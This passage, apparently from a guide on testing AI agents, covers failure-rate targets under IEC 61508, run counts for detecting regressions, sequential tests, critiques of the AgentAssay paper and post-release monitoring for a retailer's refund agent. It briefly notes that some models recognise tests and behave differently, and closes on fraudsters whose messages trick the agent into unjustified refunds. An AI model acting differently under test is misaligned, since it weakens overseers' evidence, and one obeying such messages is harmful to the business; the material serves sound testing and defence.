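Engineers already use fault trees and the beta-factor model to assess equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. The main international standard is IEC 61508, which covers electronic and programmable systems that protect people from harm. It defines four safety integrity levels, each with a range of acceptable failure probabilities. For a protection system that acts only on rare occasions, they are:

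| Level | Probability of failure each time it has to act | Clean tests to rule out a higher rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

An agent could produce these numbers of clean runs on different tasks. GPT-5-mini had a perfect record on nine substances, but the upper limit on its failure rate is still 28%, which would not meet even level 1.

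Systems in frequent use have to meet hourly limits instead, and level 1 allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. An agent as busy as the retailer's handles about 420 requests an hour, so it must fail dangerously on fewer than one request in 42 million. Demonstrating that would take about 125 million runs without a dangerous failure.

Clean tests are also only part of what the standard requires. Because software faults are design faults, its part on software regulates how people develop the program. The draft of the new edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), includes requirements for specification, testing of individual modules, verification and modification. An agent built on a commercial language model would meet some of these requirements only in part:

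| Requirement | How far an agent can meet it |
|---|---|
| Specify what the software must do | Possible for fixed fields such as an amount, but much harder for judgements about a dispute |
| Test each module | Possible for the surrounding software, but a model's weights do not divide into modules with separate specifications |
| Verify each stage of development | The operator usually has no access to how the provider trained the model |
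| Control modifications | Difficult if the provider can replace the model without notice |

The last problem also affects research. Tunctürk and colleagues used general names for two of their models, without specifying a dated version, so nobody can be sure of repeating the test on the same models.

A good record in use may not be enough to show that a system is reliable. The IEC has revised its guidance on "proven in use" evidence, which relies on a product's operating history. This evidence is most convincing when neither the product nor its use has changed, and a hosted model may not stay the same long enough to build up such a history.

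The new edition will address AI, but it leaves much of the detail to other documents. According to IEC (2026), voting on the first part closed on 13 November 2026, and it will replace an edition from 2010. The standard will sort AI techniques into classes by how well existing safety methods apply to them. A draft scope published by BSI, the British standards body, covers class I directly, and class II only with additional requirements from a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not mention class III, for which no adequate methods exist, but BSI's draft scope for the software part does mention it. Another part of ISO/IEC TS 22440, which gives examples of its application, was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

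ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, also describes a more practical arrangement, in which a safety function without AI guards equipment that AI controls. The retailer's equivalent is the code that blocks refunds to any account except the one that paid. The agent misdirects about one refund a day. If the code misses one in 1,000 of these, one gets through about every 1,000 days, well within the target of one a year. Showing that the code is this reliable takes 3,000 tests with deliberately wrong accounts and no misses, instead of 11 million runs of the agent.

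This calculation again assumes that the agent and the code fail independently. If the agent looks up the wrong order and the code checks the account that paid for that order, the code will approve the refund. If a tenth of misdirected refunds arise this way, one will get through about every ten days. To prevent this, the code should confirm from the customer's login that the order belongs to them, without relying on the agent's lookup.

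## Detecting that an agent has become worse

Whenever the retailer changes the agent's prompt, model or tools, it has to find out whether the new version is worse. A few runs aren't enough to tell, because both versions fail at random.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Before comparing two versions, the retailer has to choose three numbers: the smallest drop in the success rate that matters, the chance it will accept of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the chance it will accept of missing a drop of that size. For example, if the old version succeeds on 90% of difficult requests, the retailer might want to detect a drop to 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop.

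If it knows the old rate $p_0$ exactly, it only has to run the new version. The number of runs needed to detect a fall to $p_1$ is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.282\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

A value drawn from a bell curve is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average 5% of the time, and more than 1.282 above it 10% of the time. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the formula gives about 100 runs. With 103 runs, the retailer could raise the alarm at 16 or more failures. An unchanged agent would then cause a false alarm 5% of the time, and 10% of the time the retailer would miss a fall to 80%.

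Usually the old rate is itself an estimate from a limited number of runs. The errors in both estimates then matter, and each version needs

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,\bigl(p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\bigr)}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

runs, which is about 215 here, or 430 in total. Smaller drops take far more:

| Fall in the success rate | Runs of the new version, if the old rate is known | Runs of each version, if both are measured |
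|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 100 | 215 |
| 90% to 85% | 360 | 750 |
| 90% to 88% | 2,070 | 4,190 |
| 99% to 98% | 1,180 | 2,530 |

The software company Red Hat suggests far fewer runs in its 2026 guide to testing agents. A tester sends each query eight times, and the agent passes if it picks the right tools in at least 85% of runs, or seven of the eight. An agent that picks correctly 90% of the time would fail this test 19% of the time, and one that has fallen to 80% would pass it half the time. Requiring only six correct runs would cut the false alarms to 4%, but the worse agent would then pass 80% of the time. Eight runs are enough to catch a large drop in accuracy, such as when an agent starts searching the web in response to every greeting.

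### When the evidence is inconclusive

A short test may show no significant drop simply because it was too short to detect one. If the retailer treated every such result as a pass, it would let bad changes through, so it needs a third verdict. It can calculate a 90% confidence interval for the drop and compare the interval with zero and with the 10 points that matter (the results are invented):

| Old version succeeds | New version succeeds | Interval for the drop, in points | Verdict |
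|---|---|---|---|
| 194 of 215 | 172 of 215 | 4.6 to 15.8 | Worse |
| 194 of 215 | 192 of 215 | −3.9 to 5.7 | Not worse by 10 points |
| 45 of 50 | 42 of 50 | −5.0 to 17.0 | Inconclusive |
| 900 of 1,000 | 860 of 1,000 | 1.6 to 6.4 | Worse, but by too little to matter |

The retailer should set the 10-point margin before it sees any results, or it could pick a margin that gives the answer it wants. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) set its margin in advance. It calls two conditions equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lies within 5 points either way. It has a separate rule for declaring a difference, so some comparisons end with neither verdict.

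### Running both versions on the same tasks

The comparison is usually more precise if both versions attempt the same tasks. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, both versions succeed on 78, only the old one on 12, only the new one on 2, and neither on 8. McNemar's test uses only the 14 tasks on which the outcomes differ. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded on any of these tasks, and the chance of the new version succeeding on 2 or fewer would be 0.6%. If the same totals of 90 and 80 successes came from two separate sets of 100 tasks, the chance of the new version doing at least this much worse would be about 4%.

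The gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two versions' results on a task. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of tasks. Adapted to a test that looks only for drops, it is

$$N = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,\bigl(v_0 + v_1 - 2\rho\sqrt{v_0 v_1}\bigr)}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

where $v_0 = p_0(1-p_0)$ and $v_1 = p_1(1-p_1)$. With a correlation of 0.5, the retailer needs about 112 tasks instead of 215. If both versions fail purely at random, the correlation is zero and pairing saves nothing.

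In 40 comparisons of language models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. In 11 of the 40, the models were still too close for a test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection to separate them. He also warns that the sample size is easy to get wrong. Three of the five formulas and calculators he tried return a figure for a single group, so a user who multiplies it by $1-\rho$ gets half the number of tasks needed.

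Small benchmarks can miss sizeable changes even with pairing. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) considers a paired comparison on 60 tasks, where a two-sided test can reach significance only if at least six tasks change, all in the same direction. A change that truly improved 5% of tasks would reach significance only 7.9% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take 157 tasks. The same figures apply to a change that ruins 5% of tasks.

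### False alarms across many tests

A 5% false alarm rate applies to one test. If the retailer tests 20 kinds of request separately after each change, an unchanged agent will cause at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The Holm correction limits that chance to 5%. The tester sorts the results from strongest to weakest. The strongest has to be significant at 5% divided by the number of tests, the next at 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that isn't significant. The correction makes real drops harder to detect. With 50 kinds of request, the strictest step would require about 480 runs of each version instead of 215. The retailer might prefer a single test of the overall rate, with separate tests only for the few kinds of request where failures are expensive.

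False alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms when harmful changes are rare. Suppose one change in 20 lowers the success rate by 10 points and the others have no effect. Out of 1,000 changes, the test would catch 45 of the 50 harmful ones and raise false alarms for about 48 of the rest, so only about half of the alarms would be real. Repeating the test after each alarm would clear most of the harmless changes.

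The retailer can also check its test by comparing the old version with itself. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) describes 52 comparisons between two sets of runs of the same agent. McNemar's test found a significant difference in three of them, close to the expected 5%. But in a simulation that drew on twelve runs of each agent, the test gave false positives in 22.3% of cases for one model and 17.3% for another. According to the paper, these rates do not measure the test's general reliability, because every case reused the same twelve runs. They do show that an unusual run can mislead a tester who keeps reusing it as the baseline.

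### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

If the new version fails its first ten runs, the retailer has little need for the other 93. But it can't apply an ordinary significance test after every few runs and stop at the first significant result, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced tests at the usual 5% level, the false alarm rate rises to about 14%.

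The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with a sequential test, which stops as soon as the results so far are decisive. The tester keeps a running score that compares two possibilities, a success rate of 80% and one of 90%. A failure is twice as likely at 80% as at 90%, so it adds

$$\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} = 0.693$$

A success is slightly less likely at 80%, so it changes the score by

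$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} = -0.118$$

With 5% false alarms and 10% misses, the tester stops at one of two limits:

$$\ln\frac{1-0.10}{0.05} = 2.89 \quad\text{(worse)} \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.10}{1-0.05} = -2.25 \quad\text{(not worse)}$$

Five failures in a row are enough for the first verdict and 20 successes in a row for the second. For longer tests, the limits translate into numbers of failures:

| Runs so far | Stop with "not worse" | Continue | Stop with "worse" |
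|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 failures | 1 to 6 | 7 or more |
| 50 | Up to 4 | 5 to 10 | 11 or more |
| 100 | Up to 11 | 12 to 18 | 19 or more |

The test takes about 54 runs on average, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for the fixed test. If the agent has fallen to 50%, it takes only about ten runs. It takes longest when the true rate is around 85%, averaging about 80 runs and sometimes many more. The retailer should therefore set a maximum in advance and call the result inconclusive if the test reaches it. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that the stopping point varies from one test to the next, which makes results harder to reproduce.

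Wald's test assumes the old success rate is known exactly. If the retailer measured 90% but the old version's true rate was 87%, an equally good new version would fail the test about a quarter of the time. The retailer therefore needs many runs of the old version before it can rely on the figure of 54.

Newer methods based on e-values also let a tester stop at any time. An e-value works like the winnings from a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. A gambler who starts with one dollar and makes fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so a tester who raises the alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) points out that this holds even if testing stops because the testing budget ran out. In the retailer's test, each failure would double the winnings and each success would reduce them by a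 ninth. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) extends the guarantee to many comparisons at once, so that the chance of any false claim stays below 5% at every look.

### AgentAssay

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines many of these methods, including the three verdicts, Wald's test and the Holm correction, in software for testing agents. Bhardwaj tried it on five models in three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code), using 7,605 runs that cost $227 in total. The paper reports that Wald's test needed 78% fewer runs than a fixed test, that a test on records of behaviour detected 86% of changes while pass/fail testing detected none, and that the full system saved 100% of the cost.

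The 78% saving is a best case, because every run in this comparison succeeded. When nothing fails, Wald's test for a ten-point drop from nearly 100% always stops after 22 runs, as it did here. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the test saves about half the runs. The fixed test of 100 runs is also an odd baseline, because Bhardwaj's own formula for a fixed test gives 190 runs for such an agent, and his formula for comparing two versions gives 215 runs of each version.

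To get more information from each run, Bhardwaj summarises its log as a "behavioral fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and what it cost. Hotelling's T² test then compares the average fingerprints of two sets of runs. This is reasonable because a change in behaviour could show up before there are enough failures to detect a drop in the success rate. But the success rate never dropped in the experiment, so pass/fail testing was correct to detect nothing. Bhardwaj mentions no deliberate change to the agents and writes that experiments with planted regressions (changes known to make an agent worse) are still in preparation. Without a known change, nobody can tell whether the fingerprint test's 86% detection rate reflects correct detections or false alarms.

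The figures are also inconsistent. The detection rate for fingerprints is 86% in the results table but 79% to 80% in parts of the text, and the rate for the full system is 94% in one place and 98% in another. The 250 fixed tests of 100 runs each would have taken 25,000 runs, over three times the total for the whole study, so the tests probably reused recorded runs. In the main experiments, the average run produced only 106 to 561 tokens, depending on the model, so the tasks were much shorter than most work people give to agents.

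The 100% saving means the full system made no new runs. Recorded runs cannot show how a new version behaves, and Bhardwaj acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that detecting a regression requires running the new version. Recordings of the old version can still save up to half the cost of a comparison, if its tools and underlying model have not changed since.

His rule for declaring a regression has a more serious flaw. It requires both a significant result and an observed drop at least as large as the smallest one that matters, which here is 10 points. If the true drop is exactly 10 points, the observed drop will be smaller than that about half the time, so the rule misses about half of such drops however many runs the retailer makes. The paper claims to prove that the rule misses at most 10% of them. The retailer can avoid this flaw by requiring only a significant result.

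Bhardwaj is the sole author and published the work as a technical report without institutional backing. That doesn't make it wrong, and he has released the code and data, but a co-author or reviewer would probably have caught some of these errors. The three verdicts and Wald's test are sound without his experiments, but the claim that fingerprints detect regressions depends entirely on them, and so far it has little support.

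Recorded runs are more useful for testing changes to the software around the model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays the model's recorded responses while new code handles the rest of the run, so the model's randomness cannot affect the result. On six recorded failures, with simulated model calls, the tests failed for faulty code and passed for corrected code every time. The method can't test a new prompt or model, because the recorded responses came from the old one.

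### When a changed sequence of actions matters

*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) gives a more carefully defined test of whether an agent's behaviour has changed. Like the Princeton study, it compares both the mix of actions in different runs and their sequence. It measures the difference between two sequences by how many actions must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. If the refund agent used to look up the order, check the policy and pay, and now checks the policy first, the mix of actions is the same but the sequence differs.

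The test compares the average similarity within each set of runs, $S_{\text{old}}$ and $S_{\text{new}}$, with the average similarity between the sets:

$$S_{\text{old}} + S_{\text{new}} - 2\,S_{\text{between}}$$

If both sets come from the same pattern of behaviour, this value is zero on average. The researchers average it over all tasks and check whether the result is significantly above zero. They use the test to compare one agent's behaviour on original and altered tasks, but it would work equally well for comparing two versions of an agent.

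In one experiment on coding tasks, researchers moved the problem description from the instructions to a simulated issue tracker. An agent using the model Kimi-K2 then solved only 25.3% of the tasks. It took much the same mix of actions as before (a similarity of 0.93 out of 1), but in a considerably different order (0.55). In another experiment, they asked for function calls in the data format XML instead of JSON. The same agent's success rate fell to 0.1%, because it wrote XML with missing brackets and mismatched tags. Wald's test would usually have caught this second drop within five runs, so the retailer would not need a test on sequences to notice it, but the sequences are more useful for finding the cause.

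An agent can also perform badly while its sequence of actions stays stable. On data transformation tasks, an agent using GPT-5-mini kept almost the same mix of actions after the changes (a similarity of 0.96 to 0.98), but its answers were consistently wrong.

Raj and colleagues argue that differences late in a run are more worrying than early ones, because agents often explore at the start. When they reordered the column headers in a database, GPT-5-mini's runs differed mostly in the first quarter, while Kimi-K2's differences were centred near the middle. The argument is plausible for a refund agent, which gathers information first and pays at the end. However, their main analysis doesn't compare the failure rates of runs with early differences and runs with late ones.

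They also test whether an agent's pass/fail results are perfectly consistent. A single disagreement between two runs disproves perfect consistency, so we learn little from a significant result when an agent fails at random. Testing whether the new version is less consistent than the old one would be more useful.

A changed sequence of tool calls most clearly points to worse results when the agent skips a required step, such as checking the customer's identity before paying. Red Hat has testers list the expected tools for each query, which catches such cases, but someone has to update the lists whenever the tools or prompts change. For other changes, the retailer needs graded runs to tell whether the new behaviour goes with more failures, because a version that skips a redundant lookup will look different and may be better. Comparing sequences can also miss the most expensive failure, a refund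 to the wrong person, because it can involve the same tools in the same order as a correct refund.

### After release

Once the agent is in use, the retailer can have staff grade a random sample of, say, 300 requests a day. At a failure rate of 1%, they should expect about three failures a day. A control chart, which factories have used since the 1920s, plots the daily count against a limit, usually three standard deviations above the average. Here, nine or more failures would exceed the limit and trigger an alarm. False alarms would occur about once in nine months, but if the failure rate doubled to 2%, the chart would take six or seven days on average to signal the change.

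A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small, lasting changes faster than the control chart because it adds up evidence over several days. It works like Wald's test, except that the score never falls below zero, so a long good period cannot hide a later decline. To detect a doubling of the failure rate from 1% to 2%, the chart adds 0.693 to the score for each failure and subtracts 0.010 for each success. With the alarm set at a score of 5.5, the retailer would notice the doubling after about four days, with no more false alarms than the control chart.

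An agent may become worse because of an unannounced change to the hosted model or the software that runs it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to detect such changes. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These vary slightly from request to request, so a statistical test compares their averages over two periods. In experiments on small models, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

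Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 hosted models every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models whose weights are public. They note that only 23% of the available models on the service OpenRouter return the probabilities their method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the replies and costs a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods. Both methods can show that a model has changed, but not that it has become worse, so an alarm is a reason to run the graded tests again.

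The requests can change too, as when disputes became more common after Christmas. To tell such causes apart, the retailer can run the agent every week on a fixed set of test tasks and compare the results with those for live requests:

| Fixed test tasks | Live requests | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | The model, the prompt or a tool |
| Unchanged | Worse | New kinds of request, or errors in live data |
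| Worse | Unchanged | Outdated test tasks or answers, or a change that affects only rare requests |

The fixed tasks need to be replaced occasionally, because developers may gradually adjust the agent to them. The retailer could also run the new version on real requests alongside the old one, without carrying out the new version's decisions. This gives a paired comparison on the current mix of requests, although customers cannot respond to what the new version would have said. Some models also recognise tests and may behave differently in them, which makes test results weaker evidence of how they behave in actual use.

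Hostile users break the assumptions of both tests and charts, because they don't choose their requests at random. If a message tricks the agent into an unjustified refund one time in 100, a fraudster who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then share the message with others. Twenty such refunds among 10,000 requests would raise the failure rate by only 0.2 percentage points, and a sample of 300 requests would include fewer than one on average. Red Hat recommends keeping a growing file of known attacks and continuously testing the agent against it. This shows whether a change has reopened an old weakness, but not whether the agent can resist a new attack. To catch new attacks, the retailer should watch for unusual concentrations, such as many refunds to one account or many nearly identical messages. It should also keep the limits on what the agent can pay.
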